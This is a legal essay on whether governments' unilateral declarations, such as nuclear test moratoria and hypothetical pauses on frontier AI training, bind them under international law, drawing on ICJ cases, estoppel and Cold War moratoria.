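Mali's case shows that a president can say plainly that his government will do something and still not commit it. Mali and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) fought over their border in December 1974, and the Organization of African Unity set up a mediation commission. In April 1975, Mali's president told Agence France-Presse that his country could not justify fighting over a strip of land. He said "my Government will comply with the decision" even if the commission decided that the frontier ran through Bamako, Mali's capital.

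Burkina Faso later argued that this statement bound Mali to a line that the commission's legal experts had proposed. Mali replied that its president had made "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences". A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) ruled for Mali on this point but did not rely on the claim that he was joking. It said it had to be even more cautious about a declaration with no particular recipient, and noted that nothing had stopped the two countries from agreeing in the normal way that the commission's conclusions would bind them both.

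The Chamber contrasted this with France's position in 1974. France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia and New Zealand without weakening its claim that the tests were lawful, so it could commit itself only by a unilateral declaration. That distinction is sensible as one piece of evidence, but if it were a general rule, the 1974 principle would rarely apply, because states can nearly always sign an agreement in theory. A government that declares a moratorium because negotiations have stalled is in a better position than Burkina Faso to argue that the normal method was not available.

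The second failure concerned Nicaragua. In July 1979, shortly before it took power, the revolutionary junta wrote to the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas. The junta said it intended to install the new government peacefully, respect human rights and hold free elections, and it invited the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights to visit "as soon as we are installed". Six years later the US Congress cited Nicaragua's alleged breach of its "solemn commitments" in connection with American support for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government.

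In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the International Court of Justice accepted that a state could in principle bind itself to hold elections, but it could not infer a legal undertaking from the Nicaraguan junta's letter. The promise of elections was "an essentially political pledge", made to the Organization of American States and to the Nicaraguan people, who were meant to be its first beneficiaries. The junta had also said plainly that Nicaraguans would decide their own domestic policy.

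The International Court of Justice added that even a binding pledge would not have helped the United States. Nicaragua had made the pledge to the OAS, which alone could monitor it, and no breach of such a commitment could justify the use of force. Many announced pauses share a weakness of the junta's pledge, which is that they are not addressed to the states that might invoke them. A government that tells its voters it will slow down AI development to protect them is mainly addressing its own public, so other states will find it harder to claim that it made them a promise.

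Vague wording was decisive in Rwanda's case. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda in 2002, relying on the Genocide Convention's clause that sends disputes to the Court, but Rwanda had entered a reservation to that clause. In March 2005 Rwanda's justice minister told the UN Commission on Human Rights that "past reservations not yet withdrawn will shortly be withdrawn". Congo argued that this committed Rwanda to lifting the reservation.

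Rwanda argued that a justice minister could not bind the state on such a matter. The International Court of Justice rejected that argument because human rights fell within her responsibilities and she had said she was speaking on behalf of the Rwandan people. But it found her statement too imprecise to bind Rwanda. She had not mentioned the Genocide Convention clause or made clear which treaties she meant, and "shortly" was not a precise time-frame. The Court also noted that she had been presenting her country's general human rights policy, and concluded that she had made, at most, a very general declaration of intent.

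Bolivia's case against Chile failed for a different reason, since Chile had been clear about the subject. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, and for decades Chilean officials said they were willing to discuss giving it access to the sea. In a note of June 1950, for example, Chile described itself, in its own translation, as "open formally to enter into a direct negotiation" to find a formula. In Bolivia's translation, Chile was "willing" to do so.

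The International Court of Justice held in *Obligation to negotiate access* (2018) that the choice of translation made no difference, because either version expressed willingness to negotiate and not an obligation. It took the same view of a declaration the presidents of Bolivia and Chile signed in 1975, undertaking to "continue the dialogue" on problems including Bolivia's lack of a coast. Bolivia had presented these documents as agreements. The Court found that Chile's purely unilateral statements also expressed only willingness, and that nothing in their wording or circumstances showed that Chile meant to take on a duty.

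Under the judgment, repeating a statement of willingness does not make it binding. The French statements of 1974 did reinforce one another, but French officials were repeating that something would happen, whereas Chilean officials repeated only that they were open to something. A government that declares every year for a decade that it is ready to pause frontier training, if others are, will not create a legal duty through repetition alone.

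### Assurances given to a court or panel

Governments have been much more successful at binding themselves when they meant to. They do this most often when another state asks the International Court of Justice for provisional measures, which are interim orders that protect that state's rights until the judges decide the case. A government can sometimes avoid an order by promising not to do what the other state fears.

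In 2009, Belgium asked the International Court of Justice to order Senegal not to let Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, leave the country. Habré was living in Dakar, and Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute him or send him to Belgium for trial. Senegal's president had suggested in interviews that Habré might be allowed to leave. In response to a judge's question, Belgium said that a clear and unconditional declaration by Senegal's agent, its official representative in the case, could be enough. The agent then formally assured the Court that Senegal would not let Habré leave while the case was pending. The Court took note of the assurance and made no order. It did not discuss whether the assurance was legally binding, but its decision makes little sense unless it was. Senegal kept its word, and a special court in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

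Australia's undertaking to Timor-Leste in 2014 was binding but incomplete. In December 2013 Australian agents had seized documents from the Canberra office of a lawyer who was advising Timor-Leste in an arbitration against Australia. Australia's attorney-general promised the International Court of Justice in writing that the government would not use the material except for national security, and Australia confirmed that he had authority to bind it under international law. The Court said it had no reason to doubt Australia would comply, since a state that makes such a commitment is presumed to act in good faith. But the undertaking still allowed Australia to use the material for national security, and Australia had promised to keep the documents sealed only until the Court decided on interim measures. The Court therefore ordered Australia to keep them sealed for longer and to make sure nobody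 used them to Timor-Leste's disadvantage.

Azerbaijan's case came after its army took control of Nagorno-Karabakh in September 2023 and more than 100,000 ethnic Armenians fled. At a hearing that October, its agent undertook, among other things, to do everything in Azerbaijan's power to ensure the safety of the remaining residents and the safe return of those who wanted to come back. In its order of 17 November, the Court held that these undertakings were legally binding, but it still ordered Azerbaijan to ensure safe return and to report on what it was doing. In 2013, the Court had similarly issued an order even though Nicaragua's agent said that his government considered itself bound not to dig further in a disputed border area. The Court did not consider that assurance enough because people under Nicaragua's jurisdiction had already violated an earlier order there.

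The fullest reasoning comes from outside the Court. In 1999 a World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute panel considered Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which allows the American government to retaliate against foreign trade practices. The European Communities complained that the statute let officials find another country at fault before the WTO had ruled. The panel agreed that the statute's text alone created a serious threat of a breach. But the US administration had told Congress in 1994 that it would wait for the WTO's findings, and its lawyers repeated this to the panel. The panel held that these statements removed the threat.

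The panel reasoned that a state should not normally be bound by a casual remark from one of its many representatives, or by something a lawyer says in the heat of argument. It considered the American statements different because they expressed an existing policy, and because officials had made them deliberately and for the record, repeated them in writing, and confirmed them at a second hearing when they could have retracted them. The panel warned that if the United States went back on the statements, its finding in America's favour would no longer hold.

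| Speaker | Words | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| President of Mali, 1975 | "my Government will comply with the decision" | News agency interview | Not binding: no particular recipient, and a formal agreement was possible |
| Nicaraguan junta, 1979 | Plans for a peaceful transition, human rights and free elections | Letter and peace plan sent to the OAS | Not binding: a political pledge |
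| Rwandan justice minister, 2005 | Past reservations "will shortly be withdrawn" | Speech to a UN human rights body | Not binding: no named treaty or date |
| Chilean officials, over several decades | Willing or "open" to negotiate sea access | Diplomatic notes, declarations and speeches | Not binding: willingness only |
| US officials, 1994–1999 | Would await WTO findings before condemning a country | Statement to Congress, repeated to a WTO panel | Accepted; the statute survived on that condition |
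| Senegal's agent, 2009 | Habré would not leave while the case was pending | Hearing on interim measures | Accepted; no order |
| Australia's attorney-general, 2014 | Seized papers not to be used except for national security | Written undertaking to the Court | Binding, but an order followed |
| Azerbaijan's agent, 2023 | Would do all in its power for residents' safety and return | Hearing on interim measures | Binding, but an order followed |

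### What separates the two groups

Neither the speaker's rank nor publicity explains the difference. Mali's president had far more authority than Senegal's agent, and all eight declarations were public in some sense. Precision does not fully explain it either. The Malian president's sentence was at least as definite as Azerbaijan's promise to do all in its power, which leaves much room for excuses.

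The speakers whose declarations were found binding were answering a specific fear that an opponent had raised in a formal proceeding. They knew that judges might rely on the answer in reaching a decision, and they had lawyers and time to choose their words. A government that speaks in those conditions can hardly claim later that it was only describing its plans. None of the four declarations found not binding was made in a similar setting, although Rwanda's minister spoke while Congo's case was pending.

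Part of the pattern probably has a less flattering explanation. When a court accepts a state's assurance, it can refuse or soften an order against that state, so the state wants its words to be found binding and nobody argues very hard that they are not. In the four failures, the other side wanted to use the words against the state that had spoken them. Burkina Faso would have gained territory, Congo a court to sue in, and the United States an excuse for supporting an armed rebellion. Bolivia would have forced Chile to negotiate over its own coastline. Judges may ask for more evidence when so much follows from a few sentences.

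On either explanation, assurances in court are weak support for the claim that a state is bound by a pause it announces to the world. They are also not entirely gratuitous, since the state giving them hopes to avoid a court order. France's case remains the main judicial precedent for a binding declaration made outside a court, and even France made its declaration while two lawsuits were under way. The technology minister who announces a twelve-month halt with no dispute pending is closer to Mali's president than to Senegal's agent. She could strengthen the case that the halt is binding by naming the states to which her government is making the commitment and having the foreign minister send it to them in writing.

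### Whose understanding of the words counts

All these decisions refer to intention, but lawyers disagree about what that means. Some look for what the government actually wanted when it spoke. They argue that states make international law largely by consent, so a court that binds a government against its will has invented a rule for it. The Chamber in Mali's case wrote that "it all depends on the intention of the State in question". Judge Federico de Castro applied this approach in his 1974 dissent. He saw no sign that France had wanted to create an international obligation with the force of a treaty, and thought France regarded its statements as political ones about national defence.

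Franck took the other view of the French statements, that intention means what the words and circumstances conveyed to other states. A further argument for this view is that a government may not have a single intention. France's president, defence minister and foreign ministry could each have had a different idea of how far they were committing the country. The Court's reliance on good faith and trust also supports this view, because other states can only trust what they hear.

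The second view fits the cases better. In each, the judges examined the text, the audience and the setting, even when they described this as a search for the author's intention, and they did not ask for cabinet minutes. During the Commission's work, Rodríguez Cedeño proposed that courts might also consult a declaration's preparatory documents, as they sometimes do with treaties, but most members opposed this. Unlike a treaty's drafts, which all the negotiating states can usually see, the drafts of a unilateral declaration may exist only in the declaring state's files, and that state could choose which to produce.

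On a third view, a state is bound because of the expectations it raised, whatever it intended. This is a more honest account of a case like France's, where there was little evidence that the state wished to be bound. But it would make governments answerable for other people's hopes, and it does not explain why Bolivia lost at the International Court of Justice. After decades of talks, including a Chilean proposal in the 1970s to cede a strip of coast in exchange for territory, Bolivians had good reason to expect more negotiations, but the Court looked for words of obligation and found none.

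The outward test can also work against a complainant. If a leaked memorandum showed that the technology minister and her colleagues had privately meant to bind their country, a vague announcement would still not create a legal duty, because other governments could not have known of that intention when she spoke.

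## When a binding declaration may be withdrawn

Suppose the technology minister did bind her country, and her successor wants to resume training before the twelve months are over. The last of the International Law Commission's ten principles forbids a state to revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily. It lists three factors for judging whether a revocation is arbitrary: any terms in the declaration about revocation, how far those to whom the state owes the duty have relied on it, and the extent of any fundamental change in circumstances. The Commission described this list as open-ended and did not rank the factors.

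Governments and scholars disagreed widely about revocation, as Rodríguez Cedeño's last report to the International Law Commission shows. South Korea thought a state should need the consent of the other states concerned to revoke a declaration. The jurist Julio Barberis considered a promise irrevocable unless its context or nature suggested otherwise, while the Spanish scholar Cesáreo Gutiérrez Espada presumed the opposite. In 1960 Gerald Fitzmaurice, who was then drafting the law of treaties for the Commission, had proposed that a state could normally withdraw its declaration but would have to compensate states that suffered certain losses as a result. Germany said that nobody could answer the question in the abstract, and the final principle is closest to that view.

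### What the Court denied France in 1974

The principle comes from one sentence in the 1974 judgments, where the International Court of Justice found that France's undertaking could not be interpreted as made "in implicit reliance on an arbitrary power of reconsideration". The Court did not explain this finding, but it needed some limit on withdrawal to justify ending the cases, because the dispute with Australia and New Zealand would have remained if France had been free to drop its promise a week later.

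In the 1974 Nuclear Tests cases, the International Court of Justice found that France's undertaking to stop atmospheric tests could not be interpreted as having been made "in implicit reliance on an arbitrary power of reconsideration." This finding interprets what French officials said and does not lay down a rule for all declarations. The word "implicit" leaves a state free to openly reserve the right to change its mind, and "arbitrary" leaves room to reconsider on good grounds. The Court did not say which grounds would be good enough, whether France would have to give notice, or who would decide if the parties disagreed.

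France had itself argued for a much wider freedom to withdraw. In April 1957 its representative told the UN Security Council that Egypt could amend or annul its declaration on the Suez Canal unilaterally, just as it had made it. That position is hard to reconcile with the Court's statement.

### The declaration's own terms, and notice

A state that declares a pause for a fixed period does not need to revoke it when the period ends, because the duty expires. The duty also expires if the declaration names an event that will end the pause and that event occurs. A state may also reserve a right to withdraw early. The difficult cases arise when a state tries to withdraw before the date it named, or when it never named one.

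The International Court of Justice (1984) considered an attempt to narrow a declaration without the promised notice when Nicaragua sued the United States over its support for the contras. In 1946 the United States had declared that it accepted the Court's jurisdiction and would give six months' notice before ending this acceptance. On 6 April 1984 the US Secretary of State sent the UN a letter excluding disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua filed its case three days later.

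The Court held that the United States could change or end its declaration, a power it called "inherent in any unilateral act of a State". But the United States had freely chosen the six-month clause and had to comply with it, so the letter came too late to block Nicaragua's case.

The United States also argued that Nicaragua could end its own 1929 acceptance at once because it had no time limit, and that reciprocity gave the United States the same freedom towards Nicaragua. The Court replied that reciprocity applies to the substance of commitments, not to the formal conditions for ending them. It added that a right to end an indefinite declaration immediately was "far from established". Good faith seemed to the Court to require reasonable notice, as the law of treaties does for treaties of unspecified duration, and three days was not reasonable.

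Judge Stephen Schwebel, dissenting from the International Court of Justice's judgment, thought that Nicaragua could have ended its acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction at any moment. He pointed out that the UN and the Court had accepted Indonesia's withdrawal from both the organisation and the Court's Statute on 24 hours' notice. That precedent is weaker than it sounds, because when Indonesia returned in 1966, the UN treated its absence as a break in cooperation rather than a withdrawal.

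The notice rule may not apply to a declared pause. The Court did not need the rule to decide the case, since the six-month clause was enough. It also described acceptances of its jurisdiction as a network of bilateral engagements, in which each state consents toward others that have also consented, whereas a government that announces a training pause to the world has no such partners. The International Law Commission excluded these acceptances from its study, and its tenth principle does not mention notice.

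Even so, the rule probably carries over in some form. The Court based it on good faith, which is also the basis of binding declarations in general, and quoted the 1974 judgments at length in support. Rodríguez Cedeño thought another of the Court's statements in that case, that a state may not amend its solemn commitments as it pleases, applied to unilateral declarations generally. In a 1998 case, the Court explained how to interpret acceptances of its jurisdiction, and the Commission considered that reasoning fully applicable to unilateral declarations.

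The appropriate length of notice is much less certain. If a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 requires at least twelve months' notice where it allows withdrawal. Requiring notice before a state leaves the Court's jurisdiction stops it from avoiding a lawsuit it expects. If a state planned to resume training, notice would give other countries time to restart what they had stopped, so a reasonable period might depend on how long that takes.

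### Reliance

The tenth principle makes reliance a factor in whether a state may withdraw its declaration. This partly addresses Franck's concern that a state might be unable to withdraw a promise that had not yet affected anybody. If nobody has changed their plans because of the declaration, the state is still bound by it but has a better chance of ending the obligation.

The International Law Commission must mean that reliance makes a declaration harder to withdraw, but its commentary is muddled. It mentions reliance in the same sentence as clauses that allow a state to terminate its declaration, as if both made withdrawal easier. The commentary describes reliance using a phrase from the 1984 judgment, in which the Court defined estoppel by reference to states led "detrimentally to change position or suffer some prejudice". The standard is therefore fairly demanding, and a government that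 merely issued a press release welcoming a pause would not meet it.

The principle leaves open whether a state may withdraw if it pays compensation. Rodríguez Cedeño suggested, as a possible development of the law, that states whose expectations had been seriously disappointed should be able to claim reparation if the declarant acted arbitrarily or in bad faith. Under Fitzmaurice's proposal, by contrast, a state could withdraw lawfully and still owe compensation. Compensation would be a poor substitute for a pause that others wanted for their own safety.

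### Changed circumstances

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but its conditions are very difficult to meet. The circumstances that changed must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the parties must not have foreseen the change. The change must also radically transform the obligations still to be performed, and the state invoking it must not have caused it by breaking an international obligation owed to another party.

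In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that changed circumstances entitled it to terminate a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary cited political changes in both countries, the project's reduced profitability and advances in environmental knowledge. The Court held that these changes, even taken together, did not radically transform the obligations that remained under the treaty. It added that such a plea should succeed only in exceptional cases.

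Whether the test should be as strict for declarations as for treaties is debatable. The American scholar Alfred Rubin saw no apparent reason why a state should find it harder to end a unilateral obligation than a treaty. One could argue that it should be easier, since nobody gave anything in return for the promise. On the other hand, a declarant chooses its own words, so a government that left out an exit clause has a weaker claim to sympathy than one that had to negotiate the text with an opponent.

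The tenth principle refers to the "extent" of a fundamental change, suggesting a matter of degree, but the International Law Commission's commentary requires a state to stay within the "strict limits" of article 62. The two can be reconciled if a change that meets the treaty test would justify withdrawal by itself, while a smaller change could still help show that a government had a serious reason and was not acting arbitrarily. That reading fits an open-ended list better than an all-or-nothing test. It also fits the drafting history, since Rodríguez Cedeño had proposed allowing termination only where a fundamental change made the declaration impossible to fulfil, and the Commission did not keep that condition.

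Article 62 is also hard to apply to a declaration because only one state consented, and other states may not know what its consent depended on. If courts use what other states could see to judge whether a state intended to be bound, they should presumably judge the basis of its consent the same way. A government could then rely on a change in circumstances that it had named publicly or that were obvious at the time, but not on an assumption recorded only in its cabinet papers.

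### Estoppel

Estoppel may also prevent a declarant from going back on its word, even if it never meant to be bound. The complaining state must show that the statement was clear and consistent, that it came from someone with authority to speak for the declarant on the subject, and that the complaining state was entitled to rely on it and did so to its loss.

Litigants often plead estoppel, but it has rarely succeeded, according to JD Supra's *The Chagos Arbitration*. The United States tried it in the Nicaragua case, arguing that Nicaraguan officials had indicated in 1943 and in the 1950s that their country had not accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that these remarks, which included doubts an ambassador expressed in diplomatic conversations, fell far short of supporting an estoppel.

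Mauritius did better against the United Kingdom. In 1965, three years before Mauritian independence, Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius to use the islands as a military base. At talks at Lancaster House in London, British ministers undertook to return the islands once Britain no longer needed them for defence, and to use their good offices to keep fishing rights available to Mauritius as far as practicable. On 1 April 2010, Britain established a protected area around the archipelago. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration (Mauritius v. United Kingdom)* (2015) describes the arbitration that resulted.

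The tribunal declined to decide who had sovereignty over the islands but held Britain to its undertakings. Unusually, the detriment it found was that Mauritius had passed up opportunities because it trusted the British assurances, as a summary in the Cambridge International Law Journal explains. This matters for declared pauses because a country that holds back in response to a rival's pause may have little detriment to show other than the models it did not train.

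The tribunal also explained that estoppel can help a complainant who might not be able to prove a binding promise. A state does not need estoppel if the commitment was unequivocally binding. Estoppel applies when a state's original legal intention is unclear but another state has legitimately relied on its words. *The Chagos marine protected arbitration* (Appleby, 2015) likewise identifies estoppel as the reason Britain had to meet its obligations.

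The award is still an imperfect precedent for a pause that a government announces without being offered anything in return. Britain gave its undertakings in exchange for Mauritian ministers' agreement to the separation, and repeated them after independence. The tribunal treated them as part of an agreement that became international when Mauritius became a state, and used estoppel to support this conclusion. The facts are closer to Ihlen's exchange with Denmark than to France's announcements. According to *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration*, an article about the tribunal's jurisdiction, few people would have predicted when states adopted the law of the sea convention in 1982 that a tribunal sitting under it would enforce a colonial-era undertaking.

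Estoppel protects only a state that relied on the statement, whereas any state to which a binding declaration was addressed can ask the declarant to respect it. In practice, this difference may matter little for a training pause, because a government cannot resume training towards some countries and not others. If one country has a good estoppel claim, the declarant has to maintain the pause or wrong that country.

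### A 24-month pause at month nine

Suppose a president tells the UN General Assembly that her country will start no AI training run above a stated size for 24 months. The declaration is binding and contains no exit clause. A rival government cancels a large order of chips, disbands a training team, and publicly cites the declaration as its reason. Nine months later, the president has lost an election, a third country has caught up with her country's best models, and her country's new government wants to resume training runs above the limit.

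The declaration's text weighs against withdrawal by the new government. Its predecessor chose the 24 months freely, as the United States chose six months' notice in 1946, and fifteen of the 24 months remain. The rival's reliance also weighs against withdrawal, because its losses are substantial and it recorded at the time why it incurred them.

The new government would rely mainly on the third country's progress, but a state that pauses for two years can foresee that others will catch up. Its duty is still to refrain from large training runs, even if complying now puts it at a greater strategic disadvantage. The election does not justify withdrawal either, because the state made the commitment and is still the same state. If a new government could cancel its predecessor's declarations because it disagreed with them, any declaration could end at the next election. That is close to the arbitrary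 power that the Court refused to read into France's promise. The withdrawal would very probably be unlawful, and the rival would also have a good estoppel claim.

Changing one fact at a time can alter this result:

- **The declaration allows withdrawal on 90 days' notice.** The government may leave, but only after 90 days. The rival has little ground for complaint, because it relied on a promise that it knew could end.
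- **The rival never cut its programme, or cut it earlier to save money.** This is the hardest variation. The duty still exists and the 24 months still count against withdrawal, but nobody has lost much. If the government gave several months' notice and explained why the third country's progress mattered, a court might find that it had not acted arbitrarily.
- **The third country has not caught up.** The government now has nothing to offer except its own change of policy, and loses clearly.
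- **The president said that the pause was safe because no other country was within two years of catching up.** The third country has now removed a basis that everyone could see. The government's case is much better, though under the strict treaty test it would still have to show that its obligation had been radically transformed.
- **The third country uses its new models to attack the declarant's power grid.** The government could plead necessity if resuming training were the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Even then, necessity would only excuse non-compliance while the danger lasted. It would not end the declaration.
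- **The president gave no end date.** The government no longer has a fixed period against it, but it would still need a reason for leaving and would probably have to give the rival reasonable notice.
- **The rival agrees to release the declarant.** Its reliance no longer stands in the way. Because the president addressed all states, however, others could still object, and the rival cannot waive their rights for them.

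### A pause that lasts while others hold back

Suppose the president had promised to refrain from large training runs only "for as long as other countries do the same". If the third country caught up by carrying out such a run, the pause would end under its own terms. The new government would not be revoking anything, so it would not have to show that circumstances had fundamentally changed. The rival's losses would not prevent the government from resuming large runs, because the rival knew about the condition when it cancelled its chips. The Soviet Union set a similar condition in December 1986, when it said it would resume nuclear tests as soon as the United States held one.

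The dispute would then be about whether the condition had been met. The third country might have caught up through better algorithms, or by stealing the weights of someone else's model, without exceeding the stated size. In that case it "held back" in the sense the president had used, and her country would still be bound. Her country would also still be bound if "other countries" clearly referred only to the rival, for instance because she had named the rival in the previous sentence.

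If the government only suspected a secret training run, it would resume at its own risk. The condition depends on what other countries do, not on what the government believes they do, so a mistaken government would break its promise even if it acted honestly. It also could not rely on a violation it had arranged, for example by secretly supplying the third country with chips, because the principle of good faith would prevent it from benefiting from its own scheme.

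A brief violation may end the promise permanently or only suspend it, depending on the wording. If the third country trains one model and then stops, "for as long as" suggests that the president's promise has ended for good. If she had said "whenever other countries hold back", the duty would arguably return once that country stopped training.

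## How states have kept and ended their own moratoria

Governments have attached terms and conditions like these to real moratoria since the 1950s, and they have ended several of them. How they did so is evidence of whether they thought a moratorium was legally binding. A government that believes it is legally bound will usually give a legal reason for stopping, such as that the duty has expired or that circumstances have changed. Rivals that also think it was bound will probably accuse it of breaking international law as well as of bad faith.

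### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would hold no more for six months. The United States was about to begin its own series. Western governments replied that unilateral declarations were worthless without inspection, as Australia's prime minister, Robert Menzies, recalled in *Statement by the Prime Minister*.

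On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to withhold American nuclear tests for one year from the start of test-ban negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing.

The Soviet Union tested again within days. Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), issued on 7 November, that this relieved the United States "from any obligation under its offer", but that the country would continue its suspension for the time being. "Obligation" is the closest he came to describing the halt as legally binding, and he used the word when saying that the United States was no longer bound.

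The Soviet tests then stopped too. On 28 August 1959 the Soviet government announced that it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did, and that only their resumption would make it "free of this pledge", according to *Atom Tests* (The Press, 1959).

Eisenhower extended the American halt to the end of 1959, and politicians openly debated whether it should continue. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reports that New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, argued on television for resuming tests, perhaps underground, so that the country would not fall behind. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, said that the moratorium would expire two days later and that the United States would then consider itself "free to resume nuclear weapons testing". He promised only to announce any resumption in advance.

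That statement does not settle whether the United States had been legally bound until then, because a binding promise with a fixed term would also have expired. But from January 1960 the United States was promising only to give notice before testing again, and it held no tests for another twenty months.

The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it was resuming tests. It began on 1 September and held more than 40 in two months. Its pledge was supposed to lapse if the Western powers resumed testing, but neither the United States nor Britain had tested since 1958. France, another Western power, had been testing in the Sahara since February 1960, but those tests could hardly count as a resumption because France had not begun testing when the Soviet government made the pledge.

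The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, defended the decision on 9 September, saying that NATO was feverishly preparing for war and that ignoring the possibility of an attack would verge on irresponsibility. Saudi Arabia's delegate recounted his remarks at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1178th Meeting* (1961).

Under the standards the International Court of Justice adopted in 1974, the United States could reasonably have claimed that the Soviet Union had broken a binding promise, because the Soviet government had publicly named the one event that would release it and then resumed testing although that event had not happened. But the White House (1961) accused it of "complete hypocrisy" and disregard for the United Nations, and concluded that the United States had to decide "what its own national interests require".

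The American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson (1961), proposed a ten-point response in *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations*. He wanted to take a resolution to the Security Council, let the Soviet Union veto it, turn to the General Assembly, and have President Kennedy announce American tests only after a last appeal had failed. He did not suggest accusing the Soviet Union of breaking a legal duty. On the telephone that evening, he described the Soviet decision as "not a blow; it is a bonanza". Kennedy (1961) ordered underground tests on 5 September, before this diplomacy had run its course, saying that the Soviet tests left him no other choice.

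Some delegates at the UN used legal-sounding words. The American negotiator Arthur Dean said the Soviet Union had violated the moratorium. At the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1182nd Meeting* (1961), Argentina's delegate called the resumption a "breach of the voluntary moratorium", and Pakistan's complained that anyone could arbitrarily break a moratorium of this kind.

A year later, at the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1252nd Meeting* (1962), Sweden's delegate also called the Soviet resumption of testing a violation of the moratorium. Yet he said in the same speech that the moratorium had involved no internationally binding commitment, and that the world would have condemned the Soviet Union more strongly for breaking a formal treaty. This suggests that calling the resumption a violation did not mean much in law. The delegate of the Ukrainian Soviet Republic, defending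 the Soviet side, likewise said that the moratorium had not rested on any international agreement.

India came closest to claiming a duty existed. In July 1961, before the Soviet resumption, it asked the General Assembly to discuss the "obligations of States to refrain" from renewing tests. But the memorandum its representative submitted (Jha, *Continuation of Suspension of Nuclear and Thermo-Nuclear Tests*, 1961) urged states to "undertake" not to contemplate resuming unilaterally, which they would hardly have needed to do if they were already bound. In November the Assembly expressed "profound regret" and urged the nuclear powers to refrain from tests until they had concluded "internationally binding agreements" (UN General Assembly, *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the First Committee*, 1961). The vote was 71 to 20, with 8 abstentions.

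In an address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had secretly prepared its tests for many months, and that the United States now knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He had considered keeping American laboratories ready to test at short notice, but thought it impossible to keep leading scientists working on experiments that might never happen. The Soviet pledge of 1959 covered only explosions, so the secret preparations did not contradict it.

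### The Soviet moratorium of 1985 to 1987

The Soviet Union tried a unilateral halt again under Mikhail Gorbachev. The United Nations' *Letter dated 85/07/31 addressed to the President of the Conference on Disarmament* (1985) records his announcement of a moratorium on all nuclear explosions from 6 August 1985 to 1 January 1986. He offered to extend it if the United States also stopped.

Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests several times, even though the United States kept testing. In December 1986 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February, after a halt of almost nineteen months.

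The Soviet Union could resume testing without breaking its word because Gorbachev had declared the moratorium for short periods and then named the event that would end it. The United States had no grounds for complaint because it had refused to join. This case is therefore weak evidence on whether the moratorium was binding while it lasted.

### Promises about other weapons

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons and confine its biological research to defence. He attached no conditions or end date. The United States never withdrew the promise, and the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty banning such weapons, largely replaced it on entering into force in 1975. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear ones, so the United States gave up little by keeping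 the promise.

Russia, by contrast, declared a moratorium on missiles that it wanted. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, saying that Russia was violating it. President Vladimir Putin then said that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO did not find this credible because it believed that Russia had already deployed a prohibited missile.

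In November 2024 Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. By then, noted Cleobury, the arms-control specialist who classes moratoria as political commitments, Russia was warning that it would revoke the moratorium if the United States carried out plans to deploy missiles in Europe and Asia. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry cited such deployments and announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by its self-imposed restrictions. "Bound" could suggest a legal duty, but any such duty ended under its own condition. Western governments mainly disputed whether Russia had ever observed the moratorium, and do not appear to have argued that it had legally bound Russia.

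North Korea announced in April 2018 that it would stop nuclear tests and launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles. It named no date or event that would end the halt. At the turn of 2020, its leader, Kim Jong Un, said he saw no reason to remain bound by a commitment that had no other party. That argument contradicts the Court's 1974 rule that a declaration can bind a state even if it gets nothing in return. North Korea launched an intercontinental missile in March 2022, but it had not carried out another nuclear test by then.

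UN Secretary-General António Guterres described a North Korean launch as a breach of the moratorium the country had announced in 2018 and a clear violation of Security Council resolutions. The resolutions, which had prohibited such launches since 2006, were the stronger legal ground, so North Korea's critics did not need to argue that the announcement was binding too.

On 18 April 2022 Vice-President Kamala Harris pledged that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of missiles launched from Earth against satellites. The pledge had no condition or end date, but it did not cover lasers, weapons already in orbit or missile tests that destroy nothing. That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on other states to make the same commitment. Cleobury still listed the moratorium as current in November 2024. He thought no country opposed the idea in principle, though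 some did not want to support an American initiative. The United States had a strong interest in the moratorium because it operates more satellites than any other country and debris from such tests endangers them.

### The testing moratoria since the 1990s

The five permanent members of the Security Council have kept the longest moratoria. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991, the United States in September 1992, France in January 1996 and China in July 1996.

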